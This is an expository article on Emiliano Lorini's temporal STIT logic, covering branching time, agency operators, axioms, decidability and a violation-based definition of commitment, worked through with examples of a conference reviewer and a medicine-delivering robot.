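# Emiliano Lorini's temporal STIT logic: choice, time, commitment and moral agency

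## Background: describing choices, time and obligations in logic

Temporal STIT logic, or T-STIT, is a formal language for stating what agents bring about by their choices, and when. STIT stands for "seeing to it that", and STIT logics describe an action by the result it guarantees. Emiliano Lorini, a logician at the French research organisation CNRS and the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT, presented the temporal version in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (2013) and used it to define commitments between agents.

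In an example from that paper, the programme chair of a conference asks a committee member to review some articles. The member accepts by e-mail but has not yet reviewed anything. She now owes the chair the reviews, but she has not broken her word, because she may still do the work next week. If she never does it, she wrongs the chair. A formula for this situation has to specify that the reviewer herself produces the reviews, because it isn't enough for them to appear in the system some other way. It also has to refer to later times, some of which may never come about, and have a way to mark a failure of duty. Logicians had worked on agency, time and obligation for decades before Lorini combined them in T-STIT, which draws on all of that work.

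### Possible worlds and branching time

Modal logic is the common tool for describing choices, time and obligations. It extends ordinary propositional logic, in which sentences are simply true or false, with operators for the way in which a sentence is true, for instance necessarily, always, or as a matter of duty. The standard semantics evaluates sentences at possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. A model has a set of worlds, a relation specifying which worlds are alternatives to which, and a record of the basic facts at each world. The formula □φ ("box φ") is true at a world when φ is true at all of its alternatives. ◇φ ("diamond φ") is true when φ is true at at least one alternative, so it is equivalent to ¬□¬φ.

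A different relation gives the box a different meaning. If the alternatives to a world are the times after it, the box means "always from now on". If they are the outcomes that an agent's choice leaves open, it means "the agent guarantees". In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) calls a logic modal in this broad sense when its grammar can build new sentences from sentences, as in "a sees to it that Q". Because the result is also a sentence, the operators can be nested, for example to say that an agent sees to it that something will happen later.

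Most work on STIT starts from the picture in Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu's book *Facing the Future* (2001), where time is a tree whose points are moments. The tree branches only towards the future, so every moment has a single past but may have several possible continuations. A history is one complete course of events, represented by a path through the tree that cannot be extended.

On such a tree, the truth of a sentence about the future, such as "the reviewer will deliver", depends on the history as well as the moment. STIT therefore evaluates every sentence at a moment and a history together. The formula □φ expresses historical necessity and is true when φ holds on every history through the present moment, while ◇φ is true when φ holds on at least one of them.

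Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, gives an example of a tree with three histories. A person's arm is down at the first moment, and it is up at a later moment on only one history. Fφ means "φ holds at some later time", and Gφ means "φ holds at all later times". If φ is "the arm is up", then at the first moment, along the history on which the arm goes up, Fφ is true, and so is "possibly G¬φ", which means that possibly the arm will never be up. So what will happen is not always inevitable. But if something was the case in the past, it was the case on every history through the present moment, and nobody can change it now.

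### Choices and what they guarantee

STIT adds agents to the tree by specifying their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) motivates this idea by observing that an agent usually cannot pick one possible future and make it actual, but can act to rule out some futures that were possible until then. STIT therefore divides the histories through a moment into groups, separately for each agent, and each group is one choice open to that agent. Choosing restricts the future to one group, which usually contains more than one history. A choice in this sense need not involve deliberation. Ramírez Abarca, for example, counts raising an arm as a choice even if the agent didn't consciously decide to raise it.

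The main operator of T-STIT is [i]. The formula [i]φ means that φ holds on every history within agent i's present choice, so the choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. The operator is called the Chellas operator after the philosopher Brian Chellas, who examined Belnap and Perloff's theory in light of an early proposal of his own in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*.

Ramírez Abarca gives an example in which an agent called Mitya has three choices, which divide six histories between them. His arm is up on all three histories in the first choice, down on the only history in the second, and up on one history and down on the other in the third. If Mitya makes the first choice, he sees to it that his arm is up. If he makes the third and his arm goes up, "the arm is up" is true but "Mitya sees to it that the arm is up" is false, because the same choice could have ended with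 the arm down. The operator thus distinguishes what an agent's choice guarantees from what merely happens after it.

The operator [i] does not distinguish what an agent ensures from what was bound to happen anyway. Suppose the sun will set this evening on every history through the present moment. Then it will set on every history within the reviewer's present choice, whatever that choice is, so by the definition she sees to it that the sun will set. In general □φ implies [i]φ, so every agent also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Many readers will think this is a mistake. The deliberative operator avoids it by adding a second condition: agent i deliberatively sees to it that φ when [i]φ is true and □φ is not, which means that φ is false on at least one history through the moment. The reviewer therefore does not deliberatively see to it that the sun will set, but Mitya does deliberatively see to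 it that his arm is raised, because it would have stayed down had he made his second choice.

Lorini nevertheless builds T-STIT on the Chellas operator, which is simpler and equally expressive. The deliberative operator can be defined as [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and [i]φ holds exactly when i deliberatively sees to it that φ or φ is inevitable. As Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) point out in *Action theories*, the Chellas operator obeys the laws of the modal system S5, because "belonging to the same choice" is an equivalence relation. An agent who sees to it that φ and ψ therefore also sees to it that ψ. The deliberative operator does not always allow this inference. If the reviewer sees to it that her report is finished and the sun will set, she deliberatively brings about the conjunction, which could have been false, but not the sunset, which is inevitable.

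The choice of operator also affects how STIT describes inaction. Refraining from φ means seeing to it that one does not see to it that φ. With the Chellas operator, this is the same as not seeing to it that φ, so everyone refrains from everything they fail to do. With the deliberative operator, an agent refrains only from what it could have done. A reviewer who lets the day pass without reviewing then refrains from reviewing, but a stranger with no access to the papers does not.

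Lorini reads ◇[i]φ as "agent i can see to it that φ", which is true when some history through the moment lies in a choice of i's that guarantees φ. This is stronger than ◇φ. If Mitya had only his second and third choices, his arm could go up, but he could not see to it that it did. Whatever holds on the actual history is possible, so [i]φ implies ◇[i]φ, meaning that an agent who sees to something can see to it.

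Lorini follows John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), which defines a group's choice as the intersection of its members' choices. A group guarantees whatever holds on all the histories that every member's choice leaves open. T-STIT has a group operator only for the group of all agents.

None of these operators represents how an agent brings about a result. Herzig and colleagues contrast "I bring it about that the computer is on" with "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button", and STIT can express only the first kind of sentence. This limitation matters little for the reviewer's promise, because the chair wants reviews and is unlikely to care where the reviewer writes them. It would matter more for a duty to use, or avoid, a particular method.

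### Obligation as the avoidance of a violation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. One way to build it is to add a new operator for "it ought to be that". In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson showed how to manage without one. Take a basic sentence V, which marks the worlds where a violation has occurred, and define "φ is obligatory" as

□(¬φ → V).

The formula means that, necessarily, if φ is false, there is a violation. It defines obligation using only ordinary necessity and the special proposition V, that there is a violation. This works only if some possible world has no violation. If V were true in every possible world, the formula would be true for every φ, so everything would be obligatory, even contradictions.

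At each moment, Horty picks out the ideal histories, those on which agents fulfil all their obligations. On the resulting definition, which Herzig and colleagues give, φ ought to be the case when φ holds on all the ideal histories. If V marks exactly the histories that are not ideal, this is equivalent to Anderson's condition, because φ holds on every ideal history exactly when every history without φ is marked V. Both definitions also wrongly make whatever is inevitable obligatory, since it holds on every ideal history. The sunset, for example, counts as a duty, just as it earlier counted as something the reviewer achieved.

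Anderson's V does not record who committed the violation or who suffers from it. Both matter for a promise, so Lorini uses a separate violation sentence for each pair of agents. The plain formula also does not require anyone in particular to act. If φ means that the reviews exist, a colleague could satisfy the obligation by writing them. Replacing φ with [i]φ makes it an obligation on agent i to see to it that φ is true.

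The account so far leaves out time. Lorini focuses on achievement obligations, which require an agent to bring something about at some point. The literature contrasts these with maintenance obligations, which require an agent to keep something true throughout. The reviewer's duty to write her reviews is an achievement obligation. If she must also keep the submissions confidential, that is a maintenance obligation, and a single leak violates it.

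A language without tenses can partly express confidentiality, by stating that a leak now is a violation now, but it can't properly express the duty to complete the reviews. If we put "the reviewer sees to it that the reviews are done" into Anderson's formula, she is in violation one minute after accepting, because she is not yet doing them. The chair may demand that she do them now or later, which Lorini expresses with F\*φ, "φ holds now or at some later time". (Its companion G\*φ, "φ holds now and at all later times", suits duties to maintain something.) With F\* in the formula, the violation occurs only on histories where she never does the reviews. Lorini's definition of commitment refines this pattern.

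The pattern is lenient because the chair cannot prove a breach as long as the reviewer can still deliver. In practice, most such obligations therefore carry a deadline. Lorini recognises this and leaves obligations with deadlines to later work.

### Lorini's papers and the case for adding time

T-STIT came in the middle of a longer series. Lorini (2023), in *Publications*, lists three related papers from DEON, a conference series on deontic logic. *A logical analysis of commitment dynamics* (DEON 2010) already described commitments in STIT and added operators for creating and cancelling them. *On the logical foundations of moral agency* (DEON 2012) dealt instead with how an agent weighs its desires against its moral values. The T-STIT article, published in 2013 in the *Journal of Applied Non-Classical Logics*, returned to commitments and based them on a full logic of time. Lorini wrote *Reasoning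 about conditions in STIT logic* (DEON 2018) with Matthias Armgardt and Giovanni Sartor.

In the 2013 article, Lorini justifies the new logic by pointing to a gap in research on the mathematics of STIT, which had concentrated on versions without tense operators. Researchers had studied whether a list of axioms yields every valid formula of these versions (completeness) and whether a mechanical procedure can tell if a formula is satisfiable (decidability). Versions with tense were, in Lorini's words, "far less well studied and understood". Tense matters because commitments and achievement obligations inherently involve time, and designers of multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, use these notions to model contracts, negotiations and dialogue.

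A few temporal versions existed by then, and Lorini explains why one of them was not enough. In 2012, François Schwarzentruber published a STIT logic whose only tense operator was "next", meaning at the following step. Repeating "next" lets us say that the reviewer delivers in one step, two steps, or any other fixed number. But she has promised to deliver at some time without saying how many steps it will take, and "next" alone cannot express that.

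## How T-STIT joins choice to time

T-STIT builds formulas from atoms p, q and so on, which stand for basic facts, using "not", "and" and the operators □, G and [i] described above, with one [i] for each agent in a finite set Agt. It also has [Agt]φ, which means that all the agents together see to it that φ, and Hφ, which means that φ held at all earlier times. The tense operators G and H cover the whole future and the whole past, and the language has no operator for the next step.

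Neither G nor H includes the present. F is short for ¬G¬ and P is short for ¬H¬, so Pφ means that φ held at some earlier time. Similarly, ⟨i⟩φ means that agent i's present choice is compatible with φ, and ⟨Agt⟩φ means that the agents' joint choice is. T-STIT (2013) has no "next" or "until" operator, unlike some later temporal STIT logics. Lorini left "until" and "before" to future work, intending to use them for commitments with deadlines.

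### Worlds and the conditions on them

A world in T-STIT is one history at one moment, so a moment with three histories running through it consists of three worlds. Each operator has its own relation between worlds. R□ connects all the worlds of a moment, and Ri connects those that belong to the same choice by agent i. RAgt does the same for the joint choice of all agents. RG leads from a world to the later worlds on its history, and RH leads to the earlier ones. [i]φ is true at a world w when φ is true at every world in Ri(w), the set of worlds that Ri connects to w, and the other operators work the same way.

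R□, Ri and RAgt are equivalence relations, so each divides the worlds into groups. RG is transitive, and every world has a later one, so time never ends. Lorini adds seven conditions, most of which have a matching axiom. In the table, R ∘ S means following R and then S.

| | In symbols | In words | Matching axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ri ⊆ R□ | Agents choose only among histories through the present moment. | □φ → [i]φ |
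| C2 | If u1, …, un share a moment, then R1(u1) ∩ … ∩ Rn(un) ≠ ∅ | Every combination of the agents' choices is possible. | (◇[1]φ1 ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φn) → ◇([1]φ1 ∧ … ∧ [n]φn) |
| C3 | RAgt(w) = R1(w) ∩ … ∩ Rn(w) | The joint choice is the intersection of the individual choices. | ([1]φ1 ∧ … ∧ [n]φn) → [Agt](φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn) |
| C4 | If v, u ∈ RG(w), then v = u, v ∈ RG(u) or u ∈ RG(v) | Later times on a history form a single line. | PFφ → (Pφ ∨ φ ∨ Fφ) |
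| C5 | If v, u ∈ RH(w), then v = u, v ∈ RH(u) or u ∈ RH(v) | Earlier times on a history form a single line. | FPφ → (Pφ ∨ φ ∨ Fφ) |
| C6 | RG ∘ R□ ⊆ RAgt ∘ RG | Nobody can now choose between histories that separate only later. | F◇φ → ⟨Agt⟩Fφ |
| C7 | If v ∈ R□(w), then v ∉ RG(w) | No world is later than a world of its own moment. | None (a rule of inference does this work) |

C2 is the independence of agents. Whatever one agent chooses, the other agents can still make any of the choices available to them at that moment. Suppose a hospital ward has a single dose of a medicine, and a robot and a nurse are both free to give it to the patient. We can't give the robot a choice that guarantees "the robot gives the dose" and the nurse a simultaneous choice that guarantees "the nurse gives the dose", because no history contains both. At least one of the choices must be weaker, such as reaching for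 the dose. In general, if one agent can now guarantee φ, no other agent can now guarantee ¬φ.

Independence also implies that, with at least two agents, □φ is equivalent to [1][2]φ. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) uses this equivalence to simplify the logic. For any two worlds of a moment, C2 ensures that agent 1's choice at the first overlaps agent 2's choice at the second, so a step along R1 and then a step along R2 lead from the first to the second. Agent 1 therefore sees to it that agent 2 sees to it that φ only when φ is inevitable, so STIT has no way to describe one agent making another do something at the same moment.

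For C3, Lorini draws a moment with two agents as a grid. Agent 1 chooses a column, agent 2 chooses a row, and their joint choice is the cell where the two meet. In Lorini's example, p holds throughout agent 2's row, so agent 2 sees to it that p. Every world in agent 1's column has p or q, so agent 1 sees to it that p ∨ q. Every history in the shared cell has q true at some later time, so together they see to it that Fq. A cell may contain several histories, because even the agents' joint choice need not determine everything that happens.

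C6 is the rule of no choice between undivided histories. Suppose v is later than w on the same history, and u belongs to the same moment as v. By C6, the history of u also passes through the moment of w, at a world in the same joint choice as w. So if two histories are still together at a later moment, the agents cannot separate them now, even by acting jointly. Lorini also uses C6 to derive that moments form a tree, which the model does not assume. One moment is earlier than another when some world in the first is earlier than some world in the second. Lorini proves that this ordering never branches backwards, so every moment has a single past.

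### A robot that can wait

Suppose a robot, agent 1, is the only agent and can either hand over some medicine now or wait. If it hands the medicine over now, history h1 results. If it waits, it reaches a later moment where it can hand the medicine over (h2) or decide never to do so (h3). Let d mean "the medicine is handed over".

At the first moment the robot has two choices, one containing only h1 and the other containing h2 and h3. At the later moment h2 and h3 are separate choices. The atom d is true on h1 at the first moment and on h2 at the later one, and false everywhere else.

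At the first moment in h2, F[1]d is true because at the later moment the robot's choice contains only h2, where d holds. But [1]Fd is false because the robot's present choice also contains h3, where the medicine never arrives. The robot will see to it that the medicine is handed over, but it isn't yet seeing to it that this will happen.

We can't avoid this by giving the robot a separate choice for h2 at the start, because C6 forbids it as long as h2 and h3 share a later moment. We would have to change the tree so that the two histories separate immediately, for instance by letting the robot start a dispenser that nobody can stop. Then [1]Fd would be true on h2.

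[1]Fd also does not imply F[1]d. Suppose the robot calls a nurse who is certain to bring the medicine but can choose whether to bring it today or tomorrow. The robot sees to it that d will be true, so [1]Fd holds. But on the history where the nurse comes today, the robot itself never sees to it that d, so F[1]d is false.

### Axioms and completeness

Besides the axioms in the table, T-STIT has the usual S5 laws for □, [i] and [Agt], and laws that make the future transitive and endless. Two more axioms, φ → GPφ ("what is, will always have been") and φ → HFφ ("what is, has always been going to be"), connect past and future.

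The axiom for C6, F◇φ → ⟨Agt⟩Fφ, is Lorini's reason for including [Agt] in the language. It means that if φ will be possible later, the agents' joint choice now leaves it open that φ will come true. On h3, for example, handing the medicine over will be possible, so the robot's choice to wait leaves a later handover open. With ⟨i⟩ in place of ⟨Agt⟩, the formula would cover only one agent's choice, whereas C6 is about what all the agents can do together.

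No axiom can express C7, so Lorini uses a rule of inference, a variant of one that the logician Dov Gabbay introduced for temporal logic. It relies on the formula

□¬p ∧ □(Gp ∧ Hp),

which means that p is false throughout the present moment but true at all earlier and later times on every history through it. The atom p thus singles out the present moment. The rule lets us infer φ if we can prove φ from this formula, provided that p does not occur in φ. This is safe because C7 guarantees that we can always choose the truth values of an unused atom in this way. If a world could be later than its own moment, p would have to be both true and false there. Lorini thought that a set of more complex axioms could probably replace the rule.

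The axioms and rules are sound and complete, meaning that they prove exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every model. Completeness is the difficult part, because it requires a model for every consistent formula. C3 requires the joint choice to equal the intersection of the individual choices, but its axiom ensures only that the joint choice is included in that intersection. Lorini therefore starts with looser, "superadditive" models, in which the joint choice can be narrower than the intersection, and shows that the same T-STIT formulas are valid in both kinds of model. The proof replaces each world with many copies, each carrying one integer per agent. Each agent's choice fixes its own integer, and the sum of the integers determines the narrower joint choice. Only all the agents together can fix the sum, so in the new model the joint choice is exactly the intersection. The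 copies satisfy the same formulas as the original worlds.

The remaining step is to find a superadditive model. Lorini uses a canonical model, whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas, and keeps only the sets in which some atom names the present moment as above. The irreflexivity rule ensures that every consistent formula belongs to such a set. The names also guarantee C7, because a named set that was later than a set in its own moment would contain both p and ¬p.

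Such axiom systems make proofs hard to find because they give little guidance on which axiom to use next. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics*, therefore gave T-STIT a calculus that works backwards from the formula to be proved, breaking it into smaller parts. Conditions such as C6 become rules about labelled worlds. The calculus is "cut-free", so a proof never needs a lemma from outside this process. Van Berkel and Lyon hope that such systems will let autonomous machines give reasons for their decisions that people can check and understand.

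### Other temporal STIT logics

Jan Broersen's XSTIT uses a single operator for action and time to express that a group sees to it that φ holds in the next state. This suits computer science, where actions typically change the next state of a system. But XSTIT has no general future tense, so it can't express that the robot will deliver the medicine at some unspecified time. It also can't distinguish F[1]d from [1]Fd, because the tense can't be placed separately before or after the choice. Its joint choices are superadditive, unlike Horty's.

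Stefan Wölfl's 2002 system is closer to T-STIT because it keeps tense and agency separate. It lacks [Agt] but adds two operators, one for what holds on all histories other than the actual one and one for what holds on all histories at the same instant. Lorini considers both unnecessary for talking about action and tense. François Schwarzentruber's logic with a "next" operator has known complexity but was introduced without axioms.

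### Which histories count

The original STIT models of Belnap, Perloff and Xu are trees with choices at each moment. Lorini left open whether these trees give the same logic as T-STIT's models of linked worlds. In *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic* (2018), Ciuni and Lorini found that T-STIT has two other equivalent semantics, but that the original trees are not equivalent to any of the three.

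One of the equivalent semantics uses Kamp frames, which have times and worlds as separate basic objects and give each world its own ordering of times. The other uses bundled trees, in which the histories are a selected set of maximal paths, with at least one passing through each moment. In a full tree, every maximal path is a history.

With discrete time, where each history is a sequence of steps like the natural numbers, the following formula separates full trees from bundled ones:

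□G(φ → ◇Fφ) → ◇G(φ → Fφ).

Let φ be "the robot is still waiting". The first part means that whenever the robot is still waiting at a later time, it could also be waiting at some time after that. The second part means that on some history, each later time of waiting is followed by another. In a full tree, the first part implies the second. If the robot waits at all, we can extend its waiting again and again. These extensions form an infinite path, and every such path is a history.

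A bundled tree can leave out the path on which the robot waits forever. It can include only a history on which the robot waits for one step, another on which it waits for two, and so on, each sharing its waiting period with all the longer ones. The robot can always wait longer, but it eventually stops on every included history. T-STIT's models allow this too, so the formula is not valid in T-STIT, even with discrete time.

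Ciuni and Lorini consider this freedom an advantage. They describe two players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. A modeller knows that player 1 will eventually stop cooperating for good, but there is no round by which this must happen. Full trees with discrete time cannot represent this, but bundled trees, Kamp frames and T-STIT's own models can. Belnap and colleagues took the opposite view of a similar case, where a radium atom may or may not decay at each tick of a clock. They hold that a history where it never decays is an objective possibility, so a model should include it. Ciuni and Lorini accept excluding such histories to predict a particular case and including them to represent everything the world allows. The choice matters a great deal for duties without a deadline, because the agent fails in its duty on the history where it keeps postponing forever.

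Unlike the 2013 version, Ciuni and Lorini's version of T-STIT also requires worlds of the same moment to agree on all atoms, which gives the axiom p → □p. Since □p implies [i]p, every agent then sees to every atom that is true. The robot's tree above breaks this condition, because d is true on h1 but not on h2 at the same moment. We would have to describe the handover by its later effects.

### Is T-STIT decidable?

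Without tense, STIT logic for individual agents is decidable. Balbiani and colleagues proved that testing whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for one agent, as in ordinary propositional logic, and NEXPTIME-complete for several, which is much harder. Horty's group logic has an operator for every group of agents. Andreas Herzig and Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that this logic is undecidable, and that no finite list of axioms captures it once there are three or more agents. T-STIT's only group operator is for the group of all agents, so Lorini conjectured in 2013 that T-STIT is decidable.

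This has some indirect support. Schwarzentruber conjectured that a fragment of group STIT without tense is decidable exactly when it can't distinguish strict joint choices from superadditive ones. The first part of Lorini's completeness proof shows that T-STIT can't distinguish them, although T-STIT has tense. With operators for every group, however, a single formula distinguishes the two kinds of model.

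In 2018 Ciuni and Lorini still described the question as open. That year, in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, Boudou and Lorini solved the satisfiability problem for a related language with "next", "until" and an operator for each individual agent. They built an automaton that accepts exactly the tree-shaped descriptions of models satisfying a given formula, then tested whether it accepts anything. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. CTL\*, the standard branching-time logic that their language extends, is in the same complexity class, so adding individual agents does not make the problem harder in this sense. With operators for groups and more than two agents, the logic again becomes undecidable.

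This does not settle Lorini's conjecture, because the language has no past tense and no [Agt], and its models are full trees with discrete time. In 2019 van Berkel and Lyon listed T-STIT's decidability as an open problem that they hoped to solve by proof search, and *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) also left it open. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) used proof search to establish decidability, but only for STIT logics without tense. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) comes closest, proving that a temporal STIT logic with "until" and obligation operators is decidable when time is discrete. Lorini's T-STIT also allows non-discrete time, and its decidability appears to remain open.

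## How commitments and obligations are defined

A commitment in T-STIT has a debtor, who owes something to a creditor. Lorini takes this idea from work on multi-agent systems by Munindar Singh and Cristiano Castelfranchi. The logic covers pragmatic commitments, which concern what the debtor is to do, such as a promise to lend you a car for the weekend. Lorini leaves aside propositional commitments, which are positions that a speaker has to stand by in conversation, such as an assurance that tomorrow will be sunny.

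For each pair of different agents i and j, the language has a violation atom v(i,j), which is true at the worlds where i is not fulfilling its commitment to j. It plays the role of Anderson's V. G\*v(i,j) then means that i will never fulfil its commitment to j, so that i wrongs j on this history. Lorini defines "i is committed to j to ensure φ", written C(i:j)φ, as

□(¬F\*[i]φ → G\*v(i,j)) ∧ ¬[i]φ.

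Under the first part, i wrongs j on every history through the present moment on which i never sees to it that φ, either now or later. The second part requires that i is not yet seeing to it that φ, so the commitment ends once i does so.

In Lorini's example, the committee member is agent 1 and the programme chair is agent 2. After the member accepts by e-mail, C(1:2)review is true. She wrongs the chair on every history where she does not review the articles now or later. Any review of the same articles before she accepted would make no difference, because the definition concerns only the present and the future.

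The e-mail does not appear in the formula. T-STIT has no rule for how promises create commitments, so the modeller has to place the violation atoms to match the agents' promises.

### The robot's commitment

We can apply the definition to the robot that may hand over the medicine now (h1), later (h2) or never (h3). Let the patient be agent 2, with only one choice at each moment so that the tree stays the same, and let v(1,2) be true at every moment of h3 and nowhere else. At the first moment we get:

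| History | Robot sees to it that d | v(1,2) always true from now on | [1]d now | C(1:2)d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Now | No | True | False |
| h2 | Later | No | False | True |
| h3 | Never | Yes | False | True |

The first part of the definition is true on all three histories, because h3 is the only one without a handover and it carries the violation mark. Whether the robot is committed to the patient therefore depends on the second part. The robot is committed if it waits, but if it hands over the medicine, it is discharging the commitment and no longer has it. C(1:2)d thus describes a commitment that is still outstanding, and the robot's present choice determines whether there is one.

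At the later moment, the robot is still committed on h3, even though it decides never to deliver, because h2 also passes through that moment and the robot could have delivered.

We could also make v(1,2) true at the start of h2, while the patient is waiting, and false from the handover on. The table would not change, because only a violation that lasts for ever counts as wronging the patient.

### What follows from a commitment

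One of the theorems Lorini lists about commitment is that an agent committed to φ ∧ ψ is committed to φ and committed to ψ. As printed, this is wrong, because it fails in a model where v(i,j) and φ are true everywhere and ψ is true nowhere. The first part of the definition then holds for any formula, and i does not see to it that φ ∧ ψ, so i is committed to φ ∧ ψ. But i already sees to it that φ, so i is not committed to φ.

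A less artificial counterexample is one where the robot owes the patient medicine and water at the same time, and is now handing over only the medicine. It still owes the two together, but by the definition it is not committed to handing over the medicine, because it is already doing that. A commitment to φ ∧ ψ does imply a commitment to at least one of φ and ψ, whichever the agent is not yet seeing to.

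Another of Lorini's theorems covers this case correctly: if i is committed to φ ∧ ψ and sees to it that φ, then i is committed to ψ. If the first theorem were right, this situation could never arise. Bringing about ψ later may not be enough, though, because the commitment to φ ∧ ψ also remains. If φ has stopped being true by then, the agent has to bring about both again.

Lorini points out that the converse of the first theorem fails too. If I have promised to lend you a car and to lend you a motorbike, I may lend them on different days, so I am not committed to lending you both at once.

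Nobody can be committed to a tautology, because every agent always sees to it that tautologies are true. If φ and ψ are bound to have the same truth value from now on, a commitment to one is a commitment to the other. This theorem is correct, but it makes commitments rather coarse. If a robot owes a patient the last dose, and handing it over inevitably coincides with emptying the cupboard, the robot is also committed to the patient to empty the cupboard. The definition also leads to Ross's paradox, an old puzzle in deontic logic. A reviewer who owes the chair her reviews is committed to reviewing the articles or shredding them, unless she is already seeing to it that she does one or the other.

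### How long a commitment lasts

Lorini's theorem on persistence is

C(i:j)φ → F(¬[i]φ → C(i:j)φ).

If i is committed now, then at some later time i either sees to it that φ or is committed. This only has to hold at one later time, so on its own it would allow the reviewer's commitment to lapse tomorrow and return next week.

T-STIT's models in fact guarantee that the commitment holds at every later time until the agent sees to it that φ. Suppose i is committed at a world w and reaches a later world u on the same history without seeing to it that φ at any time from w up to and including u. We need to show that i wrongs j on every history that passes through the moment of u and on which i never sees to it that φ from then on.

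By C6, the rule of no choice between undivided histories, any such history also passed through the moment of w and every moment between w and u. At each of these moments it was in the same joint choice as the actual history and so, by C3, in the same individual choice of agent i. So i did not see to it that φ on this history before u either, and never does so from w onwards. Since i was committed at w, v(i,j) is true on this history from w onwards, and therefore from u onwards.

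This argument also fills a gap in Lorini's proof, which relies on a lemma about joint choices. The lemma says that if the agents' joint choice guarantees that α will be true at some later time, then there is a later moment where every history has α true then or afterwards. This holds when time is discrete, but can fail when it is dense. Suppose that α is true on the actual history only once, exactly one second from now. Other histories branch off after one second, half a second, a third of a second and so on, and each has α true only once, halfway between now and the point where it branches off. Then at every later moment, α is already over on some history that passes through it. The persistence theorem still holds because it follows from the stronger property.

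### Where the definition goes wrong

The most practical difficulty is that if the robot can always wait one more day, the patient can't point to any day on which it has definitely broken its commitment. Lorini planned a version with deadlines, in which i wrongs j if i does not see to it that φ before ψ becomes true. This would help because whether i had broken the commitment could be settled when the deadline arrives.

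Under this definition, agents also have commitments when nobody has promised anything. Suppose it is noon and the sun will inevitably set this evening. At sunset, every agent will see to it that the sun is setting, because agents see to whatever is inevitable. On every history, then, each agent sees to it at some point, so the first part of the definition is true no matter where the violation atoms hold. The second part is true because the sun is not setting yet. At noon, every agent is therefore committed to every other agent to see to it that the sun sets. We could exclude such cases by adding the condition ◇¬F\*[i]φ, which requires that the agent might fail.

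A different problem arises once failure is certain. If v(i,j) is true forever on every history through the present moment, the first part of the definition holds for every φ, so i is committed to j to do everything it is not doing. It is even committed to a contradiction, since C(i:j)⊥ is equivalent to □G\*v(i,j). The robot is in this position on h3 after deciding never to deliver. We would like to describe what it owes the patient now, perhaps an explanation or another medicine, but under this definition it owes the patient all of these and their opposites.

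Because each pair of agents has a separate atom, T-STIT can represent conflicting commitments to different agents without making the agent who holds them committed to everything. Suppose the robot has promised its only dose to two patients. On every history it wrongs at least one of them, but it may wrong only the first on some histories and only the second on others. If it has instead made two incompatible promises to the same patient, both use the same atom, and every history carries a permanent violation.

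The Chellas operator also allows someone else's work to discharge a commitment. Suppose a colleague has written the reviews, and it is now settled that they are in the system. The committee member then sees to it that they are there, in the sense of [1], and her commitment ends. This may satisfy the chair, but the logic attributes to the member a result that her colleague produced. In Ciuni and Lorini's later version of T-STIT, where worlds of the same moment agree on all atoms, this happens as soon as the atom "review" becomes true, whoever made it true.

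Using the deliberative operator would avoid giving her this credit, but it would be too strict. Once the reviews are permanently there, she can no longer deliberatively see to it that they are, so she would count as wronging the chair forever just because her colleague acted first.

### Release and conditions

Lorini notes that the persistence theorem assumes that only the debtor's own action cancels the commitment. In practice, the chair could release the member by reassigning her articles to someone else.

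We can't simply add such a release to the tree. On the history where the chair releases the member and she never reviews, she does not wrong the chair, so v(1,2) is not always true there. But the definition requires a permanent violation on every history where she never reviews. The first part of the definition is therefore false from the start, so if a release is even possible, she was never committed. We could avoid this by changing the content of the commitment to "the reviews are done or the chair has released me". Once the release is settled, the member sees to this disjunction in the Chellas sense and her commitment ends. But then she was never committed simply to reviewing.

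Lorini's DEON 2010 paper instead treats cancellation as a separate operation, using a dynamic operator. Such operators describe what is true after an event changes the model, so they can represent a release better than a definition that fixes all violations in advance.

Contracts often include conditions that start or end an obligation. Armgardt, Lorini and Sartor's *Reasoning about conditions in STIT logic* formalises two kinds. With a suspensive condition, an obligation takes effect only if some event happens, as when a buyer agrees to buy a house if the bank approves a loan. With a resolutive condition, an obligation already in effect ends if the event happens. Such conditions can work retroactively, so that the law treats the obligation as having existed, or not existed, since the contract was made. To model this retroactive effect, the paper adds an operator for presumptions to STIT.

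### Adding an operator for "ought"

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, by Van Berkel and Lyon, adds an operator for obligation to T-STIT instead of defining obligation through violations. For each agent i, the formula ⊗ᵢφ means "i ought to see to it that φ". At each moment, at least one of i's choices is ideal, and ⊗ᵢφ is true when φ holds on every history in i's ideal choices. The histories in a choice are either all ideal or all not ideal, and what the agents choose now cannot change which choices are ideal.

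An agent can therefore always do what it ought to do (⊗ᵢφ implies ◇[i]φ), whereas Lorini's definition allows obligations to do the impossible. This implication also rules out the dilemma of the robot with a single dose. If the robot ought to give the dose to one patient and also ought to give it to the other, then it ought to give it to both and must be able to, which is impossible with one dose.

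The operator is less suited to a duty that can wait. Suppose we write the robot's duty as ⊗₁F\*d, "the robot ought to see to it that the medicine is handed over now or later". Waiting leaves open h3, where this never happens, so waiting can't be ideal, and in this tree the robot ought to hand over the medicine at once. Lorini's definition of commitment allows the robot to wait, because it applies to each history separately, even when several belong to the same choice.

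Van Berkel and Lyon call their logic neutral because its models do not specify why a choice is ideal. In utilitarian STIT, each outcome has a numerical value, and an agent ought to see to it that φ if every choice that does not guarantee φ is worse than one that does. A choice is worse than another if it never does better, whatever the other agents do, and sometimes does worse. They prove that their axioms are complete for the neutral models, and that models with numerical values give exactly the same valid formulas.

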